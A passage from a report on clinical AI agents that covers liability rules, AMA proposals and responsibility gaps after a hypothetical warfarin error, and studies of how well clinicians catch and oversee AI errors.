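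Suppose the expert runs each version 200 times. The list omits warfarin in 120 runs with the original prompt and in 8 with the new one. If *p₁* is the failure rate with the original design and *p₀* the rate with the alternative, the share of the original failures that the alternative would have prevented is at least

$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1} = \frac{0.60 - 0.04}{0.60} \approx 93\%$$

Civil courts usually ask whether the defect more likely than not caused the harm, so the patient needs a probability above 50%. The probability passes 50% when the original design more than doubles the risk, a threshold some American courts have used in toxic chemical cases. With failure rates of 18% and 10%, the formula gives 44%. The defect might still have caused her injury, but the reruns alone would not prove it. The expert would also have to test the new prompt on other patients, because some medicines may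 appear only in old letters.

Reruns are possible only if the vendor still has the system as it was. A case may reach trial years after the injury, by which time the vendor may have replaced the backbone model several times. Without the old model, the trace would still show which letter the agent opened, but nobody could measure how often that model would have opened it. For reruns, keeping the model version matters as much as keeping the messages.

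Judges would probably be more suspicious of other forms of attribution. US federal courts admit expert evidence only if it rests on reliable methods, and they consider the method's error rate. It would be hard to show that a language model can reliably identify the faulty step in a log, since even the best method described earlier picked the wrong step in about seven of ten failures on long logs. A proposed Rule 707, which the federal judiciary published for comment in August 2025, would apply the reliability standard to machine-generated evidence even when no expert presents it.

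The developer also has defences unrelated to how the agents worked. It can argue that software is a service or information, not a product, although that argument has become weaker. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the company behind Character.AI, a chatbot app, in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. The ruling did not decide whether the app was defective. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, says in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do.

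A warning is another defence. For medical products, the manufacturer usually has to warn the physician instead of the patient, so a vendor that told physicians to verify every medicine list may have met that duty. Federal approval can also block a claim. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that the FDA's most demanding form of device approval bars most state lawsuits over a device's safety. Devices that the agency clears through a less demanding review, and software exempt from device rules, generally lack that protection. A vendor that designs its system to avoid FDA review therefore gives up a possible defence.

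The company that trained the backbone model is less directly involved in the harm. American law usually holds a component supplier liable only if the component was defective or the supplier took a substantial part in building it into the product. It is hard to call a general-purpose model defective when it summarised the letter it was given, even though a better model might have flagged the date.

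### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union has removed several of these obstacles. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Liability under the Directive is strict, so a European patient must prove only that the product was defective and caused the injury.

The Directive also makes both points easier to prove. If the patient presents a plausible claim, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the trace. If the vendor refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, or its causal link to the injury, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient has shown that the defect or the link is likely. The vendor can rebut either presumption,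 and a complete trace is probably the best way to do it, which gives developers a reason to keep one.

A vendor cannot use a contract to escape liability to the injured person, and a physician's mistake does not reduce what the vendor owes that person. The hospital could legally become the manufacturer if it substantially modifies the system outside the vendor's control. Rewriting the records agent's prompt might count as a substantial modification, depending on how much it changes the risk.

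National law still governs claims against the physician, and against the hospital for negligence. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove in such cases, but withdrew it in 2025. A European patient may therefore find it easier to hold the developer liable than the physician, while the reverse is often true in the United States.

### Contracts that move the cost

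American developers can protect themselves by contract much more effectively. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Such terms can affect patients even though they never signed the agreement, because a court can use it to decide who had taken on the job of making the decision.

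An indemnity clause instead requires one company to reimburse another for a claim. Suppose a jury awards the woman $2 million and assigns 40% of the fault to the physician, 20% to the hospital and 40% to the developer. If each pays its own share, the developer owes $800,000. If the hospital had agreed to indemnify the developer for any claim arising from clinical use, it would have to pay that $800,000 as well as its own $400,000. The same clause could ruin a small practice, since malpractice policies often exclude liabilities that the policyholder took on by contract.

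A jury cannot get its percentages of fault from contribution scores. All four agents are part of the developer's product, so dividing the error among them does not show how much of the fault is the physician's or the hospital's.

A vendor could fairly ask the hospital for indemnity against claims that arise because the hospital supplied false records, since the hospital controls those records. An indemnity that covers the vendor's own design errors is harder to defend, because only the vendor can correct the prompt, and it would no longer pay the claims that result from leaving it as it is.

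Terms of service can also shape what counts as careful use. KevinMD's *Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor* (2026) describes them as, in effect, a list of the checks, documentation habits and supervision that the vendor expects from clinicians, most of whom never read the terms. A vendor could use that list in court to argue that the physician had skipped a step. The article is an opinion piece, but it sensibly advises developers to state performance clearly, define the intended use and offer customers real indemnification.

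### The AMA's framework and the case for a shield

The AMA published its framework as an issue brief in late October 2026. The framework gives physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy the tools distinct responsibilities for preventing harm, Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. Physicians have no say in much of how companies build clinical AI and how hospitals deploy it, so in the AMA's view they should not have to be the ones who protect patients from the harm it can do. In the framework, the AMA also criticises the indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, according to Bruce (2026) in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*.

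Two weeks later the AMA went further and called for state and federal laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. Bettelheim reports that manufacturers and vendors would be responsible instead. Hospitals, health systems, insurers and vendors would be responsible for harmful errors when they require the use of a particular product. The AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

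Healthcare Dive reported on an earlier AMA policy that developers are "in the best position to manage issues of liability" arising from system failures. This position makes economic sense because the developer can fix the records agent once for every hospital, while thousands of physicians would each have to catch the same error separately. In its comments on the White House AI action plan, the AMA also said that fear of liability makes physicians hesitate to adopt AI. Shielding them from liability might therefore also bring useful tools to patients sooner.

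The AMA gives an example close to the warfarin case, in which a system makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or outdated diagnoses and the physician may be unable to verify the inputs. In the warfarin case, however, the physician could have verified the most important input by asking the patient one question. Whether a shield would cover that physician depends on what "as intended" means. If the vendor's terms require users to confirm every medicine with the patient, the physician did not use the system as intended, and the shield would not cover her. Unless the law defined proper use, a vendor could therefore weaken the shield by adding steps to its terms that few physicians have time to follow.

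The AMA's position on oversight also makes a broad liability shield harder to justify. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) quotes the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, as saying that "physicians have to be in the loop". If patients need a physician's judgement, they can reasonably expect the physician to answer for how she uses it. A speaker at an AMA panel told physicians that they are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes", according to Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion*. These statements are compatible with a shield only if it is narrow, so that a physician answers for her own judgement but not for hidden errors she had no practical way to find.

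### Would a shield weaken care or leave patients unpaid?

Critics of a shield can argue that the threat of a lawsuit makes physicians careful, and that a protected physician would be quicker to sign. The evidence on malpractice law in general is mixed. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) studied US military hospitals, where active-duty patients could not sue over negligent care, and found suggestive evidence that immunity reduced inpatient spending by 5% with no measurable harm to patients. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black (2022) found that preventable complications in hospitals rose after five states capped malpractice damages.

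Neither study tested a shield that applies only to AI errors. Unlike general immunity, such a shield could make following the system legally safer than overruling it. A physician who suspected that the antibiotic was wrong would be protected if she signed the plan but not if she changed it. To avoid this, a law would also have to protect reasonable decisions to reject a recommendation.

The risk to compensation is easier to calculate. In the $2 million example, a shield that removed the physician's 40% share without reassigning it would leave the woman $800,000 short in a state where each defendant pays only for its own fault. If the developer also escaped liability through its licence agreement, as in Alabama, she would recover only the hospital's $400,000. The AMA's proposal would prevent this only if the law transferred the physician's share to another party and stopped vendors from contracting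 out of it. Compulsory insurance would then ensure that a small vendor could pay.

Another option is to compensate patients without asking who was at fault. New Zealand does this for injuries caused by treatment and in return bars most lawsuits for compensation. The woman would not have to prove carelessness from the trace, and her physician would have less reason to be defensive about it. But compensation alone does little to make the vendor correct the prompt, so someone would still need the authority to investigate and require a fix.

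### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers think these legal difficulties reflect a deeper problem. Andreas Matthias (2004), who introduced the term "responsibility gap", argued that it is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it. The makers of a machine that learns do not fix its behaviour in advance, and its operators cannot fully predict it. For some harms, then, nobody meets these conditions, and the machine cannot be responsible either.

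The warfarin case does not fit this argument well. Nobody predicted that the records agent would open that particular letter, but outdated medicine lists are a familiar hazard in hospitals. Someone at the vendor let the agent build a list from any document, and someone at the hospital put the system into use without checking how the agent chose its sources. They could have foreseen this kind of error, even if they could not have foreseen the exact steps the agent took. Several people each contributed a small failure, which makes responsibility hard to divide but does not remove it. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands.

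The case would come closer to a real gap in responsibility if the vendor had tested the agent on 10,000 records without an error, the hospital had monitored it well, and the patient had been unconscious, with no relative to ask. If the agent still chose the old letter, perhaps nobody would deserve blame. Medicine already has such cases, for example when a patient dies of an allergy that nobody could have known about. Even when nobody is to blame, a court can order compensation under strict liability, and a medical director can explain what happened and suspend the system.

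Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they did not cause the injury or that someone else shares the fault. The law does not make anyone morally blameworthy.

The accountability gap may still matter more for agents than for allergies, because carelessness can look like bad luck when nobody can see inside a system. Without a record of the agent's steps, a vendor that tested no records could blame an unpredictable error, just as a vendor that tested 10,000 could.

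### The physician as a crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described nearly the opposite danger, that people will too easily find someone to blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the person closest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, despite having had limited control over it. This protects the system and its makers. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, after which public accounts emphasised the operators' errors over the design of the systems.

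The description only partly fits the original warfarin case. The physician was the last person to approve the plan and is the easiest defendant to identify, but she also had real control, since one question would have revealed the warfarin. It is therefore fair that she share the blame with others.

Holding her responsible would be much less fair if the hospital had required her to use the system, given her 30 plans to sign in an hour, and put the discharge letter several screens away, and the patient had been too confused to answer. She would still have signed the plan, but with no realistic chance of finding the error. The trace could help distinguish the two situations if it recorded her workload and what she could see, as well as what the agents wrote. Whether clinicians can catch such errors even in good conditions is a separate empirical question.

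### Assigning responsibility in advance

A common reply to both Matthias and Elish is to decide who is responsible for what before the system is used. Responsibility then comes with a role, much as a ship's captain answers for the ship without having caused every fault on board. The AMA's three-way division follows this approach. For the warfarin system, the assignment might look like this:

| Role | Duty accepted in advance | What the role-holder needs |
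|---|---|---|
| Developer | Make the records agent prefer current prescriptions and show the date of its source | Test records that include outdated lists |
| Hospital | Supply current records, monitor errors and keep the trace | Staff with authority to stop the system |
| Physician | Ask the patient about blood thinners and judge whether the plan fits | Time, the source documents and freedom to refuse |

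Under these rules, all three failed the woman, and none could use another's failure as a complete excuse. The table would also have made the error less likely, because the developer would have known it was responsible for checking dates.

But a role can be assigned unfairly. The Alabama licence agreement also settled responsibility in advance, by leaving final decisions to doctors. A contract that made the physician responsible for verifying every input would create the crumple zone that Elish described. The last column of the table is therefore essential, because nobody should have a duty without the information, time and authority to perform it.

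Assigning responsibility in advance can also miss some failures. If two agents exchange messages in a way nobody anticipated and the warfarin is lost, no line in the table covers it. One solution is to make the hospital answer to the patient for anything the parties have not assigned, and let it recover the cost from the developer where the product was at fault. The hospital chose the system, usually has insurance, and is the organisation the patient knows. This would burden small clinics that have little power to negotiate with vendors, so it would work only if they could recover the money from the developer. The indemnity clauses that the AMA opposes would prevent that.

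## How well do clinicians catch the errors of AI systems?

Requiring physicians to check the system's work makes sense only if they are good at checking. AHRQ, the US agency for health-care quality research, warns that human oversight depends on people being effective and consistent reviewers, and that they aren't always. Researchers have started to measure how well clinicians check AI output, mostly by giving them a language model's advice and recording what they do with it.

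### When the advice is deliberately wrong

The most direct way to test whether clinicians catch AI errors is to plant some. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

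The average score for diagnostic reasoning was 84.9% in the group with unaltered advice and 73.3% in the group with planted errors, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points. Physicians' first diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the differences on the flawed cases were about twice as large, roughly 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the first diagnosis.

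The trial had no group that worked without AI. The comparison group received good advice, so part of the gap between the groups may come from the benefit of that advice rather than harm from the errors. Automation bias means accepting an output that one's own checking would have rejected, so to show it the researchers would need to know how well these physicians do without AI.

In an older American experiment, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays. The clinicians' baseline accuracy, without AI, was 73.0%. It rose by 2.9 percentage points when they saw predictions from an ordinary AI model and fell by 11.3 points below the baseline when the predictions came from a deliberately biased one. The experiment used image models, not language models.

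Trials like the Pakistani one may underestimate how often clinicians miss AI errors. Half of the flawed group's cases contained an error, which gave physicians good reason to become suspicious, but physicians may stop looking for errors when a system is right 98% of the time.

### Telling good advice from bad in real clinics

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied how people handle the errors a language model makes on its own. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers with three-year diplomas saw 660 patients. For each patient, the health worker wrote a care plan, received comments from a language model and revised the plan if they agreed. A physician then independently examined and treated the same patient, so the health workers' plans never affected treatment. The physician later rated both versions of the plan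 without being told which was which.

The model suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient. About 53% of them would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have taken it further away, and the effect of the rest was unclear. The health workers followed about a third of the suggestions. Dividing the study's averages gives the share they followed of each kind:

| Type of change | Followed when it brought the plan closer to the physician's | Followed when it took the plan further away |
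|---|---|---|
| All changes | 37% | 34% |
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |

Overall, the health workers barely distinguished good suggestions from bad ones. They did better on prescriptions and advice to patients, but did almost no better than chance on tests. The figures are approximate because another language model, GPT-5, classified the suggestions and a physician's plan can also be wrong.

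The health workers did not notice how little they were filtering the model's output. They reported that the model helped them provide better care in 95% of visits and recorded an error by the model in only 0.5%, although recording one required a written explanation. The on-site physicians found at least one error in 64% of the original plans and no significant improvement in the revised plans.

In one case, the model advised a health worker to confirm a positive malaria test before starting treatment. The health worker instead deleted the test from the plan and kept the drug, which made the plan worse. A hospital that audited only the model's output would have found nothing wrong, because the advice was sound.

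Clinicians can also err by ignoring good advice, which seems to have been the main problem in Kenya. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult to catch clinicians' errors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) explains that the tool runs in the background of the electronic record and responds at key points, such as when the clinician enters a diagnosis or treatment. The clinician must then decide whether any objection it raises is right.

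Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested one such system in a randomised trial with 103 clinical officers (mid-level practitioners) and 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the other patients. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial is stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a small one.

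An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's "red" alerts, which warn of a potentially harmful decision. It rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate and 42 as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The clinical officers fully followed only 195 of the 1,000, so they did not fully follow at least 723 sound alerts. The panel considered the officers' response justified in 28.4% of cases. The 42 unsafe alerts are too few to measure how well the officers resist bad advice.

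The panel may also have been too harsh, since it judged from records. Abaluck and colleagues compared the judgments of academic doctors who read the notes with those of physicians who had met the patients. They used 59 patients, selected because the physician's ratings showed serious harm or a large change. The share of plans in which the academic doctors found errors was 16 percentage points lower for the revised plans than for the originals. For the physicians who had met the patients, it was only 4 points lower, a difference that was not statistically significant.

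Most of the disagreement seemed to be about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model recommended more care. The academic doctors may have understood the long-term risk better, or the on-site physicians may have had reason to think the extra treatment would not work for those patients. Some of the Kenyan officers may likewise have had good reasons they never wrote down, although that can hardly explain seven in ten decisions.

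### Physicians who oversee an agent

The closest study of agent oversight is *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), for which Google researchers built a version of their diagnostic system AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) that works under physician oversight. One agent interviews the patient by text, a second removes any individual medical advice from the first agent's messages, and a third writes a clinical note and drafts a message to the patient with a diagnosis and plan. A physician then reads the note beside the transcript, edits whatever seems wrong, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

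The test used 60 cases played by actors. Nurse practitioners, physician assistants and early-career physicians handled the same cases under the same rules. The reviewing physicians had a median of 12 years' experience and did not know who had conducted each interview.

| Who interviewed the patient | First diagnosis correct | Reviewer approved the message, with or without edits | Reviewer's edits improved the diagnoses |
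|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE | 81.7% | 93.3% | 6.7% |
| Nurse practitioner or physician assistant | 63.3% | 93.3% | 16.7% |
| Early-career physician | 53.3% | 80.0% | 20.0% |

Reviewers' edits improved AMIE's list of diagnoses in 4 of 60 cases, made it worse in 13 and did neither in 43. The same reviewers improved the work of human colleagues about three times as often, presumably in part because that work had more to improve. Independent experts rated the reviewer's final decision favourably in only half of AMIE's cases.

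The edits may look worse than they were. AMIE's notes were long, and reviewers often shortened them, for example by deleting the reasons for a diagnosis. The experts who scored the notes may have preferred the fuller version even when the medical content was the same. The reviewers also said they wanted more ways to contact patients directly than the software provided.

Vedadi and colleagues examined the edits by hand and found that the reviewers consistently corrected facts that AMIE had invented or misstated. The reviewers had the transcript next to the note, so they could check such facts in seconds. Judging whether a list of diagnoses is in the right order is harder, because it takes expertise and the transcript does not contain the answer.

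Google has since tried AMIE with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients of a Boston clinic described their complaint to AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. A physician watched each conversation by screen sharing and could stop it if the patient was at risk, but none had to. By the rule used earlier for metformin, the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be as high as 3%. The clinic had also excluded emergencies, mental health complaints and known pregnancies.

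The result suggests that dangerous conversations were rare, but it does not show how many errors the supervisors would have caught, because nobody deliberately introduced errors to test them. This oversight also occupies a physician for the whole conversation. Reviewing AMIE's notes afterwards took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

Both studies involve an agent, but the physician's task was much like reviewing a single recommendation, because everything AMIE knew about the patient was in one readable conversation. The four-agent system in the warfarin case is harder to review because the decisive error is in a document the physician never sees. Kantor (2026), in *Agentic artificial intelligence in medicine and biomedical research*, argues that an agent's output may result from hundreds of model calls that the user never reads, so the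 supervisor has to govern a workflow instead of inspecting an answer. If each of the 20 steps in a run is right 99% of the time, and no later step repairs an earlier one, about 18% of runs contain an error.

As Kantor points out in an opinion piece, medical research has not yet rigorously studied errors that build up over dependent steps. There seems to be no published trial in which researchers corrupted one agent's message and measured whether a physician noticed. In the planted-error trials, physicians could compare the advice with the full case. They are probably worse at catching agents' errors, at least when the screen shows only the final paragraph, but nobody has measured by how much.

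### Do explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice?

Several experiments suggest that explanations of an AI system's answers mostly make people trust it more, although they are meant to help clinicians spot bad reasoning. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right, in tasks such as judging the tone of product reviews. In the American X-ray experiment, some clinicians also saw which parts of the image had influenced the biased model. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, compared with 11.3 without the explanation, a difference that was not statistically significant.

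A language model's written explanation is more persuasive than a highlighted X-ray. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports on research in which people deferred more to an AI's recommendation when they saw it before forming their own view. Among physicians, the effect was particularly strong when a language model's explanation came first, so the timing of an explanation may matter as much as its content.

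Some evidence also favours explanations. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check. When checking was still laborious, people tended to accept the answer. Solving mazes is very different from practising medicine, but the result fits what happened with AMIE, where physicians reliably corrected the facts they could look up in the transcript.

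The layout of an explanation may also affect how closely clinicians examine it. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched 12 clinicians work through complex cases. Clinicians using a chatbot tended to skim its answer for one confirming detail and move on. They compared and criticised the AI's reasoning more when the screen set it out visually. The study was small, relied on observation and interviews, and did not measure whether the clinicians caught more errors.

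These results are compatible if explanations help only when they make checking easier. In the warfarin case, the source and date of the medicine list would have done that. A fluent paragraph about why an antibiotic suits a urinary infection gives a physician more reasons to agree without making the recommendation easier to check.

A system can also warn clinicians that its advice may be wrong instead of explaining the advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a reliability score with a green, amber or red light. The score was the average rating from three language models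 of different families. Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

The trial can't show which of the two warnings helped. The method may also work less well on natural errors. ChatGPT did not make the planted errors itself, so other models have a good chance of recognising them. When a model makes a mistake by itself, models from other companies often make the same one, as the forecasting study described earlier found, so the light might be green despite the mistake.

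### Does routine use weaken the skills that review requires?

Physicians who rely on AI every day may gradually lose the ability to work without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a study of four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight possible growths. The study looked only at examinations done without the software, and doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before its introduction and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

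The drop is striking because the 19 doctors were highly experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. But the study was not randomised, and Zhou points out that the patients before and after may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The study also didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

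The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports that, in the same study, examinations with the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the earlier 28.4%. Either the doctors' skill had fallen so far that the software could not make up for it, or something else, such as a different mix of patients, lowered both rates.

Two other studies found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* evaluated 5,013 examinations by 13 doctors and found that their detection of polyps without the software did not change significantly after they had used it. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) found no decline in unassisted detection at one centre over three years. A review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the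 Polish study. Skill loss is therefore possible but not established, even in the specialty where researchers have studied it most.

Colonoscopy is a visual search, so it is unclear how far these findings apply to reviewing a treatment plan. Nobody seems to have tested whether physicians who spend a year approving a language model's plans get worse at making their own. Kantor raises a longer-term concern that oversight may now be at its peak. Today's reviewers learned medicine before AI was widespread, but their successors may have to supervise work they never learned to do.

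### When the system is better than its reviewer

The hardest objection to human oversight, raised in the case for autonomy, is that a physician's corrections may worsen the results of a system that is more accurate than the physician. This applies even when the physician is skilled and attentive.

Some evidence suggests that physicians add little to a model's performance on written cases. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 50 physicians in which access to a language model did not significantly improve their reasoning. The model alone scored 16 points higher than physicians who used conventional resources. Rahdari and colleagues describe a later trial of treatment decisions with 92 physicians, in which GPT-4 improved physicians' scores but did about as well alone as the physicians who used it.

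Whether review raises accuracy depends on three numbers. Let *s* be the share of cases the system gets right, *c* the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer replaces with right ones, and *f* the share of its right answers that the reviewer replaces with wrong ones. Review then changes accuracy by

$$(1-s)\,c - s\,f$$

which is positive only if

$$\frac{c}{f} > \frac{s}{1-s}$$

To improve the accuracy of a system that is right 80% of the time, a reviewer must be more than four times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. If the system is right 95% of the time, the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely. Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases at 95% accuracy, and the reviewer fixes 20% of its errors and spoils 2% of its correct answers. The reviewer is ten times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, but fixes only 10 cases and spoils 19, so accuracy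 falls from 95.0% to 94.1%.

The calculation counts every error equally, but some errors harm patients more than others. If the 10 cases that the review corrected include a patient who would have bled into her brain, and the 19 in which it introduced an error mostly involve an unnecessary blood test, the review was well worth doing. A hospital therefore needs to know both the number and the severity of the errors that review corrects and introduces.

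The formula also shows that the reviewer does not have to be better than the system overall, as long as the reviewer makes different errors. A pharmacist might diagnose far fewer of the journal cases than MAI-DxO and still catch a dangerous interaction that it missed. Physicians and language models do seem to fail differently in some ways, since physicians rarely invent test results and models don't get tired. But if both learned the same mistaken rule from the same guideline, the reviewer won't catch the resulting error.

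Written cases also remove the reviewer's main advantage, which is knowing things the model doesn't, because both receive the same text. In a clinic, a physician can ask whether the patient takes a blood thinner, notice that he looks grey, or know that the nearest scanner is two hours away. In the Boston study, AMIE's only information about the patient came from their conversation. Blinded evaluators found no significant difference between its diagnoses and those of the clinic's own clinicians, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective.

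However, missing information does not explain every difference. Abaluck and colleagues gave their model the physician's description of each patient instead of the health worker's. Its suggestions about tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that moved the plan further from the physician's. The advantage may also shrink as hospitals connect agents to more records and let them question patients directly.

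Patients' preferences are another reason for review. Two people with the same irregular heartbeat may reasonably choose differently between a higher risk of stroke and a higher risk of bleeding, and even perfect predictions of both risks wouldn't show which one a patient fears more. An agent could ask, so this is a stronger reason to consult the patient than to require a physician's approval. The case for physician review is stronger where patients speak more openly to someone they know, or where the system recommends a treatment without asking what they prefer.

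Review adds least when the physician has the same record as a more accurate system, no contact with the patient and only a minute to decide. If the metformin system has the right kidney results and the right dose, a physician who only repeats its reasoning will mostly agree, and some of her disagreements will be mistakes. A physician who phones the man and learns that he has been vomiting for three days has information the system lacks and a good reason to overrule it.

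## How should clinicians and hospitals oversee these systems?

Hospitals don't have enough physicians to phone every patient an AI system treats, so they have to decide which of the system's actions need that kind of follow-up and who will do it. There is little published evidence on how they make these decisions.

### Current practice

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the system after launch. The article's title overstates this finding, because a project may have had such a process without reporting it. The article doesn't name the review, which covered clinical AI in general rather than agents specifically.

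Some hospitals may not know which agents they have. *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026) discusses a survey of 250 leaders at US health-care organisations, 28% of which routinely used agents and 44% of which were piloting them. In 72% of the organisations, staff at least occasionally deployed AI tools or agents without formal approval from the IT department, yet 86% of the leaders were fairly confident that they could fully control what agents do. Imprivata, which sponsored the survey, sells identity and access management software and gave no response rate, so the percentages may not represent hospitals in general.

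Clinicians expect overseeing AI agents to be hard work. For *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026. Both groups were more willing to hand over scheduling and paperwork than tasks that involve clinical judgement. They expected agents to save time on routine work but to create new work, because staff would have to check the agents, correct them and step in. One nurse said, "The work doesn't really go away. It just shifts." Another expected to find it hard to switch off after a shift while the system kept running in the background.

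Both groups also assumed that they would remain responsible for whatever the system did, and they wanted clear rules about what it may do on its own. The interviews were mostly about expectations of agents rather than experience with them. The participants were volunteers, and the interviewer gave each a definition of agentic AI at the start, so the study cannot show how common these views are.

*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reports a reanalysis of 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians largely left trust and accountability to their institutions, but reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with an AI system's errors. Errors may go uncaught and unhandled if clinicians expect the institution to handle them while the institution expects clinicians to catch them.

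### Sorting actions by risk

A hospital first has to decide which actions need human review. Physicians who must approve every action run out of time and stop reading, but if no action needs approval, the first sign of an error may be an injured patient. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* (Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn, 2026) proposes three groups of actions for kidney care. The last column of the table applies these groups to the four-agent system from the warfarin case.

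| Group | Examples from kidney care | The four-agent system |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Watching laboratory trends, spotting missing tests, drafting notes | Collecting the patient's records |
| Confirmed by a clinician | Proposing a change of medication or a further test | Drafting the antibiotic prescription |
| Escalated to a clinician, who decides | Starting or stopping drugs that suppress the immune system, changing dialysis for an unstable patient | Choosing treatment when the infection may have reached the blood |

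The hypothetical metformin clinic let its system halve a dose on its own, the level that Liu and Liu call A3. Thongprayoon and colleagues are stricter and would have a clinician confirm the change, although they accept that the thresholds may vary with the setting and the system's maturity.

Sorting takes time because pharmacists, nurses and physicians have to go through the actions one by one, and again whenever the system gains a new tool. The usual mistake is to judge an action by how harmless it looks. Thongprayoon and colleagues place organising a patient's data in the automatic group, but the records agent lost the warfarin at that step. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* also puts summaries in a low-risk tier, but only if a person can readily verify them and they do not directly enable an action. The records agent's list fails the second condition because the treatment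 agent prescribes from it.

Administrative tasks can also carry clinical risk. Roberts and Kowalczyk (2026), in *Agentic AI in Healthcare*, describe an agent that finds patients who are due for a colonoscopy, books the appointment and sends the preparation instructions. Booking is low-risk, but the instructions may need to cover whether a patient on warfarin should stop taking it. Hospitals should therefore classify each action by its most serious possible consequence.

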